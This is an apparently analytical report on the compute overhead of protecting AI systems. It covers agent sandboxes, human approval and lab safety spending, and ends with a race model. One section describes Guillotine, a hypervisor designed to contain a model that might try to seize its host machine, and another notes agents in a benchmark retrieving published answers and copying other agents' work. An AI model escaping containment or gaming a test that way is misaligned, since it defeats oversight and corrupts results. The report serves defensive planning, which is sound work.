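A container gives a program its own view of files and processes and caps its use of CPU time and memory. The program's system calls go straight to the host's kernel, so they run at normal speed, but *Tracekit Box* (2026) points out that a kernel bug in one container affects all of them. Operators can add rules about what a program may do. *ActPlane* (2026) tested 32 such rules and found an overhead of 1.9% on a recorded agent session and 6.5% on compiling the Linux kernel. The agent session slowed down less because the agent spent much of its time waiting for the model.

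gVisor answers most system calls itself, so an attacker who takes it over still has to break into the host's kernel. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a security design for healthcare agents, puts the extra delay at about 2 to 5 milliseconds for each new network connection. Reading files in sequence has an overhead of 20 to 40%. Neither matters much when each reply from the model takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds, but an agent that spends hours compiling code would notice the slower file access. gVisor also translates memory addresses twice, which lowered its baseline memory performance in the tests of *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025).

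A microVM has its own kernel. According to *Tracekit Box*, Firecracker starts one in the low hundreds of milliseconds. In memory tests, neighbouring machines did not slow Firecracker down, because each machine keeps the memory it has claimed. However, the host can't easily take back unused memory. Bhardwaj notes that it has to request it from the guest.

Memory can limit the number of sandboxes even without virtual machines. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the container service that Amazon uses to train coding agents. One of its servers has enough processor capacity for 46 sandboxes of the usual size, but only enough memory for 21. In a sample of 198 sandboxes, programs used on average 10.5% of the processor time and 1.9% of the memory reserved for them. Slower system calls would therefore often use idle processor time that the developer has already paid for.

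Developers can block the network at any of these levels, and doing so takes little compute. Amazon's firewall rules raised the median time to create a sandbox from 2.2 to 3.7 seconds. But operators need to test that the block works. Yan and colleagues once found that all six containers labelled as having no internet access could still reach the internet, because the software had not installed the rules.

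Start-up time depends more on loading software than on isolation. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) started a container with three common Python packages on a machine that had none of the files. The container took 17.4 seconds to become ready, including 15.0 seconds to download and unpack the packages. Restoring a saved copy of the memory, with one package already loaded, took 0.29 to 0.42 seconds.

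A microVM started from a saved copy can start faster than a container. Yan and colleagues measured 0.08 seconds for CubeSandbox, a microVM system from Tencent Cloud, and 2.18 seconds for their own containers, although the microVM was smaller. Any of these methods may add too much overhead for very short jobs. *Sandlock* (2026) argues that deploying a container or microVM can take disproportionate effort for a 50-millisecond script, and aims to start in under 10 milliseconds by using restrictions built into Linux.

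A developer can use different sandboxing methods for different tasks. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) describes a training platform that offers containers, microVMs and full virtual machines, and can also run short functions in existing containers.

### Tencent's comparison of gVisor and ordinary containers

Reimplementing a kernel can break programs that depend on details of the original. In *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent* (2026), Tan, Liu and Chen report that Tencent runs millions of gVisor sandboxes a day to train agents. To find out how often gVisor causes failures, they ran 74,379 test cases from ten coding datasets in both gVisor and ordinary containers.

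| | Ordinary container | gVisor before fixes | gVisor after fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 74,379 cases | 86.78% passed | 85.18% | 86.91% |
| SWE-smith, 38,513 cases | 99.37% | 97.42% | 99.31% |
| Multi-SWE-RL, 7,046 cases | 27.73% | 20.49% | 26.81% |
| Multi-SWE-bench, 1,632 cases | 70.16% | 72.49% | 73.16% |

gVisor's small lead after the fixes is unlikely to be a real advantage, because some tests pass or fail by chance. The totals also hide differences in both directions. After the fixes, gVisor passed about 49 more cases than ordinary containers on Multi-SWE-bench and about 65 fewer on Multi-SWE-RL. Still, an average loss close to zero is a good result for a system that replaces so much of Linux.

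The comparison measures correctness and gives no general figure for speed, but it shows how an incompatibility can waste compute. A bug in gVisor's handling of one system call made a common terminal program use 96.6% of a processor core in every agent's container while doing nothing useful. Usage fell to zero after Tan and colleagues fixed the bug. Slower system calls also made some existing faults more likely to appear. One Android test that often failed under gVisor also failed in five of seven runs without it.

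Tan and colleagues run Tencent's container infrastructure and published their account on gVisor's website. They don't sell gVisor, but they chose it as their default, so they have some interest in defending it. They say it is significantly cheaper than microVMs, which "must run on bare-metal hosts" (servers without another layer of virtualisation), but they give no prices for either option. The bare-metal claim is too strong, because Yan and colleagues ran CubeSandbox inside ordinary cloud virtual machines.

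Bhardwaj recommends starting with microVMs, since engineers can often fix poor performance later but can't undo a security breach. Bhardwaj previously worked on crosvm, the Google software from which Firecracker developed. Amazon chose the weakest isolation of the three. Its sandboxes share the host's kernel and run the agent's code with administrator rights inside the container, and Yan and colleagues do not claim that they would stop a malicious neighbour. Amazon's low overhead is therefore a poor guide to what adequate protection would cost a developer worried that the model itself might try to escape.

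Amazon's figures give a sense of scale. Yan and colleagues estimate that the CPUs and memory for sandboxes cost 1.7 to 4.0% as much as the GPUs in the same training runs. Most of this isn't a cost of isolation, because a coding agent needs a computer to run its commands on anyway. Even if stronger isolation doubled the resources each sandbox needs, it would add only another 1.7 to 4.0% of the GPU cost, provided the GPUs never had to wait.

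### Four ways of running a coding agent

*The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Graviet, Pešut and colleagues, July 2026) compares the delays from four ways of running an agent's commands: a single container, a hosted sandbox service, containers managed by Kubernetes, and cloud virtual machines. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Developers usually create a new environment for each attempt, so even small delays add up.

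Graviet and colleagues used fixed sequences of commands instead of a live model. The simplest workload ran a minimal command, and the most demanding downloaded a Python project, changed its code and ran its tests. They repeated each measurement 100 times and excluded the model's running time and the scoring.

For the simplest workload, the cloud virtual machine was the slowest to start, taking up to 110 times as long as the hosted sandbox, which was the fastest. For the most demanding workload, the slowest option took only 1.9 times as long as the fastest, because every system had to spend time on the same downloading and testing. The table projects the results for attempts with 150 actions to a training run with a million attempts.

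| | Time per attempt | CPU worker-hours for a million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest system | 23.4 s | 6,495 |
| Slowest system | 42.5 s | 11,811 |
| Difference | 19.1 s | 5,316 |

Assuming a small CPU worker costs ten cents an hour, the difference is about $530, which is tiny for a training run of this size. It matters only if more expensive hardware has to wait.

The 1.8-fold difference doesn't measure the overhead of isolation, because the four systems also differ in scheduling, storage and the route that commands take, and the study didn't test any of them without isolation. All five authors work at Daytona, which sells hosted sandboxes, the type with the fastest start-up in the study. They avoided special tuning for any provider and used the same workloads throughout, but no independent group has confirmed the ranking yet.

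The route a command takes can greatly affect the delay. In Amazon's tests, Yan and colleagues sent three container-based systems a command that does nothing. The command took a median of 2.0 milliseconds in their own system, 14.3 in one open-source alternative and 203.5 in another. Over 150 actions, that adds up to 0.3, 2.1 and 30.5 seconds. They tuned their own system more than the others, so the ranking may be unfair, but a 30-second delay would far exceed anything gVisor adds to the same commands.

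### When a cheap sandbox wastes GPUs

If an agent waits two seconds for its sandbox, the delay takes up 0.3% of a ten-minute task and 10% of a twenty-second one. Whether the delay also increases compute depends on whether the GPUs can process other requests during the wait. In a busy public service they can, so the agent's user waits a little longer but the operator uses hardly any more GPU time. If there are no other requests, the GPUs are tied up but idle for 10% of the twenty-second task.

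Training is more vulnerable to delays because the GPUs that update the weights need finished attempts to learn from. In the simplest arrangement, they wait until every attempt in a batch is complete, so rare long delays can matter more than the average delay. *LEGO-RL* (2026), which describes a training system for coding agents, reports that sandbox setup is relatively fast on average but occasionally takes very long.

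Suppose a batch of 1,000 attempts runs in parallel. Each attempt normally takes ten minutes and has a 1% chance of starting a minute late. The average delay is 0.6 seconds, or 0.1% of the normal run time. But the chance that at least one attempt starts late is above 99.99%, so almost every batch takes eleven minutes instead of ten. If the GPUs have no other work during the extra minute, k is close to 1.1.

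Amazon reduces this problem by updating the model with whichever attempts have finished while others continue. In its production runs, the GPUs that update the weights still spent 65 to 78% of their time waiting for data, but sandboxes caused only a small part of this. Yan and colleagues traced which attempt ended each wait and found that the GPUs spent at most 0.9% of their time waiting for the agents' sandboxes to be created and 4.5 to 6.8% waiting for fresh sandboxes for grading. Waiting for the tests to run took another 8 to 11%, or 38% when each attempt went through two sets of tests.

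Keeping spare sandboxes ready reduced the typical wait for a grading sandbox from 6.2 seconds to 0.12 in three pairs of training runs. But it also multiplied the total processor time reserved for sandboxes by 2.46, mostly because the spare ones sat idle.

At Amazon's prices, the extra reservations for spare sandboxes would cost about 2.5 to 5.8% as much as the GPUs. The spare sandboxes reduced the time lost to creating grading sandboxes to between 1 and 2%, which saves at most about 6% of the time of the GPUs that update the weights. Only half of the GPUs in most of these runs update the weights, so the spare sandboxes may well have cost more than they saved. Yan and colleagues found no clear gain in training speed after the first step. In their simulations, deleting unused sandboxes sooner cut the idle time roughly in half.

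Sandbox companies advertise faster services as a way to reduce the time GPUs spend waiting. In *How Paper Instruments uses E2B to cut idle GPU time*, Mlejnsky, E2B's chief executive, cites a customer's tests in which E2B ran commands up to three times faster than its competitors. The article includes no measurements of GPU idle time. If commands take up 10% of an attempt, running them three times faster shortens the attempt by less than 7%.

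### Working without the internet

For most agents, the larger drawback of a sandbox is probably the work it prevents them from doing. Measuring this fairly would mean giving the same agent the same tasks with and without internet access. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) come close to this in *EverydayBench*. They gave 25 everyday tasks, such as comparing products or planning trips, to OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol.

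The agent scored 77.4% when it could search the web but its commands had no network connection, and 78.4% when it also had a browser. In a container with a full connection and no browser, it scored 79.0% with a time limit of 3,000 seconds and 73.5% with a limit of 900. The time limit made a bigger difference than the connection, and the 1.6-point gap between no connection and a full one could easily be chance on 25 tasks. The agent could search the web in every setting, so the results are only weak evidence of how it would perform in a sandbox that blocks the internet completely.

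*SQBench* (2026) contains 220 tasks modelled on professional work. The network is off for 196 of them and on for the other 24 (11%), which need online searches or current information. If an agent without internet access tried all 220 and failed on those 24, it would use about 12% more compute per completed task on average. A developer who could identify such tasks in advance would avoid the wasted attempts, but the agent still couldn't complete those tasks.

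Blocking the network can also cause correct solutions to be marked wrong. When Yan and colleagues ran 500 reference solutions to coding tasks, blocking the sandbox's outgoing traffic changed the verdict for 11 of them (2.2%). During training, such an error could penalise the model for solving the task.

Coding agents don't seem to use the web often. In the tests reported in *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026), web access made up less than 1% of their actions, even though they were free to use it. A single web request can still decide whether a task succeeds, such as when the agent must download a missing package. Developers can install packages in advance, but they can't always predict which ones an agent will need. Sivaraman and colleagues examined 6,833 recorded agent sessions and found that in 30.8% of them, the agent loaded new packages after its first step.

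*The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) used a weaker restriction because of this problem. Its agents needed to install packages but not look up answers, so they ran with the search tool disabled and instructions not to use the internet. The paper acknowledges that a real block would be more robust. A local copy of common packages would solve much of the problem, at a mostly fixed cost for storage and maintenance.

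Comparing an agent's success with and without internet access can overstate how much isolation reduces its performance, because a connected agent may find the published answer. *DoGBench* (2026), a test of writing software documentation, now blocks every connection except the one to the model. In an earlier version, the agent retrieved the original change it was supposed to reproduce in 31% of runs, and copied other agents' work on the same machine in a further 6%. Isolation can therefore make the results of safety tests more useful.

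Operators often limit an agent to a short list of websites instead of giving it full access or none. The agent can do more than it could with no access, but each permitted site is also a possible way out of the sandbox. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026), Anthropic revised its designs partly because of failures along permitted connections.

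### Human approval

Instead of restricting an agent, developers can have it ask a person for permission before it acts. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) presents sandboxing partly as a way to avoid these requests. The company's coding agent, Claude Code, can run commands without asking as long as they stay within set limits on files and network connections. In internal testing, this reduced permission requests by up to 84%. According to Anthropic's documentation, constant requests slow developers down, and people pay less attention to what they approve after many approvals.

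A sandboxed agent can therefore be more useful than a constantly supervised one, though it is less useful than an unrestricted one. The 84% figure counts requests, and neither Anthropic page gives the equivalent in hours saved or tasks completed.

People still have to approve what goes in and out of a disconnected machine. Suppose a team reviews 20 transfers a day, each review takes 15 minutes, and an hour of staff time costs $100. The reviews cost $500 a day, the same as 250 H100-hours at $2 each. A careful inspection of new code could take much longer than 15 minutes, and the agent may have to stop working until the inspection is finished.

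People cannot approve every sandbox by hand in large training runs. Amazon created 3.13 million sandboxes in two weeks. Reviewing each one for a minute would have taken about 52,000 hours, or about 650 people working full-time for those two weeks. Developers at this scale have to rely on automatic rules and reserve human review for a few important transfers, such as moving a finished model out of the isolated network.

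### Putting the model itself in a sandbox

Sandboxing an agent's commands leaves the model itself running on ordinary servers. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes using a specially built hypervisor to isolate the model as well, in case a future system tries to take control of the machine that runs it. A hypervisor is the software layer that normally separates virtual machines from their host.

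Guillotine gives the model its own processor cores and memory and puts the hypervisor on separate ones that the model can't reach. In an ordinary server, the hypervisor and its guests take turns on the same cores. Guillotine's hypervisor can pause the model, read its memory and switch it off. To use a GPU, a disk or the network, the model has to write a request to a shared area of memory. A hypervisor core examines the request, passes it on if it seems reasonable, and returns the result through the same shared memory.

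The hypervisor can switch between six levels of isolation. At the first, the model works normally under these rules. The second restricts its connections, the third cuts them off, and the fourth powers down the machine and physically disconnects its cables. The fifth damages the cables, and the sixth destroys the hardware. Any three of the system's seven administrators can tighten the isolation, but relaxing it takes five.

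Mickens and colleagues say that Guillotine would make a model more expensive to operate, but they did not build a prototype or measure the overhead. The full design would need new processors, so nobody can test it on existing hardware.

The largest compute overhead would probably come from checking GPU requests. In Asad and Grunseid's vLLM test, each decoding step took 4.51 milliseconds without protection and needed about 185 submissions to the GPU. If a hypervisor core spent 10 microseconds checking each submission, the step would take 1.85 milliseconds longer, making k about 1.4. Combining the submissions into one would remove most of this delay, as it did for confidential mode, but only if the hypervisor could check the combined request as quickly as a single submission. The proposal doesn't cover traffic between GPUs, so the overhead for a model that runs on several GPUs is even harder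 to predict.

Logging a model's computation could be a bigger problem than checking its requests. Mickens and colleagues want the hypervisor to be able to log the model's intermediate states for later inspection. A model of Llama-3-8B's size passes 4,096 numbers from each of its 32 layers to the next, or about 262 KB per token at two bytes per number. A well-used H100 can generate 13,392.5 tokens per second with a model of this size, so a complete log would grow by about 300 TB a day per GPU. An operator would have to inspect the data immediately and discard most of it, or keep only a sample.

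Guillotine would also remove some of the model's abilities. It stops the model from adding new executable code on its own cores, so programs that an agent writes would probably have to run on another machine. To prevent models from improving each other, it also blocks connections between Guillotine systems, so agents on separate installations could not work as a team by communicating directly. The design covers only finished models in use. A developer who feared that a model might become dangerous during training, the most compute-intensive stage, would need a different kind of protection.

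## What overhead does to the division of a compute budget

The overhead factor k describes a single protected job. To calculate its effect on a whole budget, a developer also needs the protected share p, the fraction of its useful work that runs under protection. Work is measured by the compute it would take in plaintext, so p is not the share of chips that protected jobs use. For slow methods, the two shares can differ by a factor of thousands.

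### The formula

Suppose a developer's work would take 100 GPU-hours in plaintext, and 10 of those hours belong to a job that needs protection with k = 3. The other work still takes 90 hours and the protected job now takes 30, so the total rises to 120. In general, the unprotected work takes 1 − p and the protected work takes pk, which gives

(1 − p) + pk = 1 + p(k − 1).

The extra compute is p(k − 1), so its share of the new total is

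s = p(k − 1) / (1 + p(k − 1)).

In the example, the extra 20 hours are 20% of the old total but only 17% of the new one.

| Protection | k | p | Compute for the same work | Share of the total that goes to protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-tuned protected hardware, inference | 1.03 | everything | 1.03 times | 2.9% |
| Protected hardware, training on one machine | 1.12 | everything | 1.12 times | 10.7% |
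| Homomorphic encryption of prompts | 10,000 | 1 part in 10,000 | 2 times | 50% |

In the last row, the encrypted job does 0.01% of the useful work and occupies as many chips as everything else combined. When k is this large, the job's share of the chips depends almost entirely on the product pk, so a mistake about how much work needs protection matters as much as a mistake about the overhead. If the encrypted job were twice as big, it would take two-thirds of the total.

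The formula applies when the developer buys more compute to finish the same work. If the number of chips is fixed, useful work falls to 1/(1 + p(k − 1)) of its original level, which is 89% in the middle row and half in the last one. A fixed number of chips is often the more realistic assumption over a year or so. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, and Anthropic says it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead.

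A developer can also start from an allowance and ask how much work it could protect. Solving the formula for p gives

p = s / ((1 − s)(k − 1)).

With 20% of the total set aside for overhead, the first part, s/(1 − s), is 0.25.

| k | Example from earlier sections | Largest share of the work that a 20% allowance protects |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 or less | Tuned protected hardware | everything |
| 1.6 | Protected hardware with standard software | 42% |
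| 73 | FlashProve's proofs of inference | 1 part in 290 |
| 10,000 | Homomorphic encryption of prompts | 1 part in 40,000 |
| 100,000 | Homomorphic encryption of generated text | 1 part in 400,000 |

If the allowance were 20% on top of the existing budget instead of 20% of the new total, the figure for k = 10,000 would be one part in 50,000.

Most developers would use several protections at once. The extra terms p(k − 1) add up when the protections cover different work, but the factors tend to multiply when they cover the same work, because the second protection also has to cover the compute that the first one adds. For example, generating FlashProve's proofs on protected hardware with a 3% overhead would raise k from 73 to about 75, a small increase compared with the overhead of the proofs themselves.

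### Turning overhead into delay

Frontier developers keep using more compute, so another way to express an overhead is to ask how long the usual growth takes to make up for it. If training compute grows by a factor of g each year, the delay in years is

ln k / ln g.

Epoch AI's November 2026 update still puts g at 5 for frontier language models since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. The table also shows a slower rate of 2.5, the growth rate for the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter.

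| k, applied to the whole training run | Delay at 5× a year | At 4× to 6× | At 2.5× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.03 | 7 days | 6–8 days | 12 days |
| 1.12 | 26 days | 23–30 days | 45 days |
| 1,000 | 4.3 years | 3.9–5.0 years | 7.5 years |
| 10,000 | 5.7 years | 5.1–6.6 years | 10.1 years |
| 1,000,000 | 8.6 years | 7.7–10.0 years | 15.1 years |

These delays are constant and don't slow the rate of growth. A developer that accepts k = 1.12 follows the same growth curve as before, but 26 days late, and the lag stays the same as long as k and the growth rate don't change.

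The conversion also treats compute as the only thing that improves models. If, each year, better algorithms tripled what a unit of compute achieves, effective compute would grow 15-fold a year, and the delay for k = 1,000 would shrink from 4.3 years to 2.6. Faster protection would also shorten the delay. Homomorphic encryption has become much faster in the past two years, and each further tenfold drop in k would cut the delay by 1.4 years if effective compute grew fivefold a year.

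The conversion is much less reliable for the large factors, because the growth it relies on requires more spending. According to Epoch AI, training costs rise 3.5-fold a year. After 4.3 years at that rate, a developer would be spending more than 200 times as much on a training run as it does today, so at k = 1,000 it could not get encrypted training just by waiting for cheaper chips. At k = 1,000,000, by the same arithmetic, a $0.7 billion run like Grok 4's would become one that costs more than $30 trillion. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts $1 trillion at almost 1% of the world's annual output, so that run would take more than a quarter of it.

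Growth will probably slow well before then. About a third of past scaling came from longer training runs, and Epoch AI expects these to reach their useful limit of about nine months around 2027. Longer runs contribute a factor of 1.4 a year, and without that, fivefold annual growth would fall to roughly 3.6-fold. OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute has also grown faster than chip production because the two firms have taken a larger share of the world's AI compute. They had 15 to 20% of it at the end of 2025, and in Epoch AI's illustration a two-firm share of 20% would double in two and a half years. There is little public data on the training compute of closed models released after early 2025.

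This matters little for k = 1.12, where growth only has to continue for another month, but the delays of several years are better read as lower bounds.

### The same factor on different workloads

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion to serve paying customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Tom's Hardware estimates that free access took at most $0.64 billion, which leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and the company's own use of Claude.

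The filing does not separate the final training run, which produces the released model, from the experiments that lead up to it. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. They put the share at 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers. The table assumes that the share is 10% for Anthropic and that none of the spending is protected yet.

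| Workload, first half of 2026 | Spending | Extra at k = 1.03 | Extra at k = 1.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying customers | $2.38 billion | $71 million | $286 million |
| Free access | $0.64 billion | $19 million | $77 million |
| Final training runs (assumed share) | $0.59 billion | $18 million | $71 million |
| Experiments, other training and internal use | $5.34 billion | $160 million | $640 million |
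| Everything | $8.95 billion | $269 million | $1.07 billion |

The purpose of the protection determines which rows the developer has to pay to protect. A treaty that requires attested training might cover only the final runs, which under these assumptions are less than 7% of the total. A developer that promises customers confidentiality has to protect only the top row. To guard the weights against theft, the developer has to pay to protect almost everything, because a thief needs only one unprotected copy, and both researchers and customers use the weights.

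The overhead factor also varies by workload. If k is 1.03 for serving customers and 1.12 for everything else, the bill would rise by about $800 million, and overhead would make up 8% of the new total. The true figure could be higher, since nobody has measured protected training across many machines. It could also be lower, because overhead that falls into idle GPU time adds nothing to the bill, and Denain and Wu point out that experiments leave GPUs idle more often than final runs do.

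With the slower methods, an extra $100 million would pay for FlashProve-style proofs of about $1.4 million worth of ordinary inference or, at k = 10,000, homomorphic encryption of about $10,000 worth.

Other developers divide their compute differently. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes OpenAI's 2025 compute as split roughly evenly between R&D and inference. A 3% overhead on inference alone would therefore have added 1.5% to OpenAI's total, but only about 1% to Anthropic's in the first half of 2026. The gap between companies is wider for final training runs. At k = 1.12, protecting those runs would have added 1.2% ($58 million) to OpenAI's R&D compute bill in 2024 and 2.7% (just under $4 million) to MiniMax's. Denain and Wu attach wide error bars to all three shares, and MiniMax's share drops to about 12% without its video models.

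Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, each percentage point of overhead across all of this spending costs Anthropic about $400 million a year. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion in 2026, so a point there costs about $500 million. These costs grow with compute spending, which the same report says is increasing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

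Average prices may also understate what the extra compute would cost. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* reports that Anthropic bought $5 billion of capacity through short-term commitments in the third quarter, at significantly higher prices than under its multi-year contracts. A developer that switched on protection without planning ahead might have to pay short-term prices too.

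If a developer can't buy more chips at any price, the cost of overhead is whatever it gives up to cover it. Anthropic says customer demand has consistently exceeded its compute. In the first half of 2026, it earned $16.29 billion from customers and spent $2.38 billion on the compute to serve them. If a 3% overhead on serving had reduced the number of requests the company could handle, it would have lost up to $470 million in revenue, compared with the $71 million it would have paid for more compute at average prices. The company would probably have limited the loss by raising prices or by taking chips from research, which would have left its researchers with less compute.

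### What developers spend on safety

No developer appears to have published an audited figure for the share of its compute that goes to safety. There are promises, proposals and a few estimates, but they measure different things.

OpenAI made the best-known promise of compute for safety research. In July 2023 it set up a "Superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and said it would dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured by then to this work over the next four years. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and never delivered the 20%.

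The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fixed amount of compute while OpenAI's total was growing fast. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 and 1.74 million two years later. A fifth of the 2023 total would be about 21,000 H100s, or 1.2% of the later total. "Secured" may have included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, which would raise the figure, but the share would still fall as OpenAI's total compute grew.

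*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a 2024 article in *Science* by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI R&D budgets on safety and ethical use. Those budgets include salaries as well as chips, so a company could meet the target with a much lower share of its compute.

Anthropic has come closest to publishing how a developer divides its compute between safety and other work. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes that developers disclose how they allocate compute. The company estimated that about 6% of its AI R&D compute went to safety in the week of 13 to 20 July. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic considers the estimate conservative and compute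 an imperfect measure, since some safety research depends more on people than on chips. Press accounts disagree about what an accompanying figure of 12% measures. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes it as the safety share within the R&D that AI systems drive, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes it as the share of all R&D compute used by AI-driven work.

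One self-reported week is weak evidence for a whole year, and Anthropic's draft prospectus does not disclose its spending on safety research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Better evidence may come from the independent evaluators Anthropic plans to embed in the company, because it wants them to monitor measurements like this one. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) also proposes metrics for tracking R&D, partly to find out whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety.

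Overhead that is a small share of the whole compute budget can still be large compared with the compute used for safety research. If the July week was typical, safety research's 6% share of the $5.93 billion comes to about $360 million for the half-year. Protecting all of Anthropic's compute at k = 1.03 would have cost $269 million, or three-quarters as much. Protecting R&D compute alone at k = 1.12 would have cost twice as much as the compute for safety research.

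Outsiders have tried to estimate the safety share from publications. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) collected 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. It used a language model to estimate from each title the probability that the work was about safety, and a regression to track how the safety share changed over time. The share fell clearly at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at DeepMind.

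This count is weak evidence about budgets. It gives a short post the same weight as a year-long project, which its author calls the analysis's biggest fault. It also compares blog posts with a full index of papers, and it leaves out the separate website where Anthropic publishes much of its alignment research. The larger problem is that companies keep secret most of their work on making frontier models more capable but are often happy to publish safety work, so a company could spend 95% of its compute on capabilities and still publish mainly about safety.

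*OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports the company's August 2026 estimate for its new monitoring. This 20% is an overhead on other work, like k, and is unrelated to the 20% promised in 2023. If the monitoring covered all of OpenAI's work and the budget stayed at $50 billion, it would take a sixth of the total, or $8.3 billion. If it covered a tenth of the work, it would take about $1 billion. The 20% overhead is well above that of tuned protected hardware, so encryption and isolation are not always the largest safety costs.

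### What to count as safety spending

Whether overhead belongs in the safety share depends on why the developer incurs it. A bank may insist that an AI company be unable to read its prompts, and the company may run the bank's requests on protected hardware to win the contract. That overhead is a cost of sales, and the company would incur it even if it had no concern about catastrophic risk. The compute used to produce a proof that evaluators demand before they certify a model is much easier to call safety spending.

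Weight security is harder to classify. Stolen weights could give criminals or a hostile state a dangerous model, but the weights are also the company's most valuable trade secret. A reasonable test is to count only the protection beyond what the company would have bought for commercial reasons alone. If a company would have accepted k = 1.03 to protect its investment but chose a stricter design with k = 1.12 because of the danger to outsiders, the safety part is the difference, 9% of the plaintext compute. This test is hard to verify because only the company knows what it would have done otherwise, and it has an obvious interest in the answer.

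Sandboxes raise a similar question. Since coding agents need computers anyway, only the extra cost of stronger isolation could count.

Counting all overhead as safety spending would also reward waste. A developer that ran everything with k = 1.25 would use 20% of its compute for protection and could claim to have matched OpenAI's old promise without doing any safety research. If all its work had the overhead that Asad and Grunseid measured with standard software (k = 1.52 to 1.64), protection would take 34 to 39% of its compute, more than the third that Bengio and colleagues asked for. Patching the software would then greatly reduce the reported safety share without changing the protection.

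Overhead can also reduce safety research, because both use the same chips. Anthropic treats its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and acknowledges in its prospectus that safety research competes with model development for compute. Suppose a developer has a fixed R&D budget of 100 units, spends 6 of them on safety research, and then puts all its R&D under protection.

| | No protection | k = 1.03 | k = 1.12 |
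|---|---|---|---|
| Units lost to overhead | 0 | 2.9 | 10.7 |
| Useful safety research, if all work shrinks equally | 6 | 5.8 | 5.4 |
| Reported safety share in that case, with overhead counted as safety | 6% | 8.7% | 16.1% |
| Useful safety research, if the other work does not shrink | 6 | 3.1 | 0 |

In the middle two rows, the developer does less safety research after adding protection but reports a much larger safety share. In the bottom row, managers take the overhead out of the safety team's allowance and leave capabilities work unchanged. At k = 1.03, this removes almost half the safety research. At k = 1.12, the allowance is too small to cover the overhead, so other work would have to shrink too.

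At an overhead of k = 10,000, one safety test under homomorphic encryption uses as much compute as 10,000 ordinary tests of the same length. To give up that many other tests, an evaluator would need a strong reason to hide its questions from the developer, especially if an isolated machine that both sides trust could hide them at a k close to 1.

A developer could avoid most of these ambiguities by reporting overhead separately from safety research. It would have to state what fraction of its work runs under each protection, the measured k, and whether customers or contracts already require the protection. Outsiders could then apply their own definition of safety spending and would notice if a growing safety share came from slower software.

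## When developers pay for protection and when they do not

A company that protects its AI systems pays the full cost, but much of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose a protection costs $300 million a year and removes a one-in-a-thousand annual chance of an accident that would do $1 trillion of damage. The expected benefit to society is $1 billion a year, so the protection is worth its cost. But a company worth $100 billion can't lose more than $100 billion, so the protection saves its shareholders at most $100 million a year on average, which is less than it costs. Competition adds to the problem, because a developer that uses compute for protection falls behind rivals that don't.

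### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns this argument into a small mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

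Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between the teams. At e = 1, a team considers losing the race as bad as a disaster.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, the most capable team wins, but its lead limits how safe it can afford to be. Take a leader that is 0.2 ahead of its closest rival, with e = 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the rival can win with any level below 0.4, which gives it almost a 40% chance of success. Holding back would be worth only 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to the rival, so it cuts its safety and overtakes. If the leader chooses 0.4 instead, the rival would have to go below 0.2 to win, and holding back is also worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The rival no longer gains by competing. In general, the leader's safety level is

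lead / e,

up to a maximum of 1. Halving the lead therefore halves the safety level.

The table applies the formulas from Armstrong and colleagues to µ = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any team's capability | Chance of disaster if everyone knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

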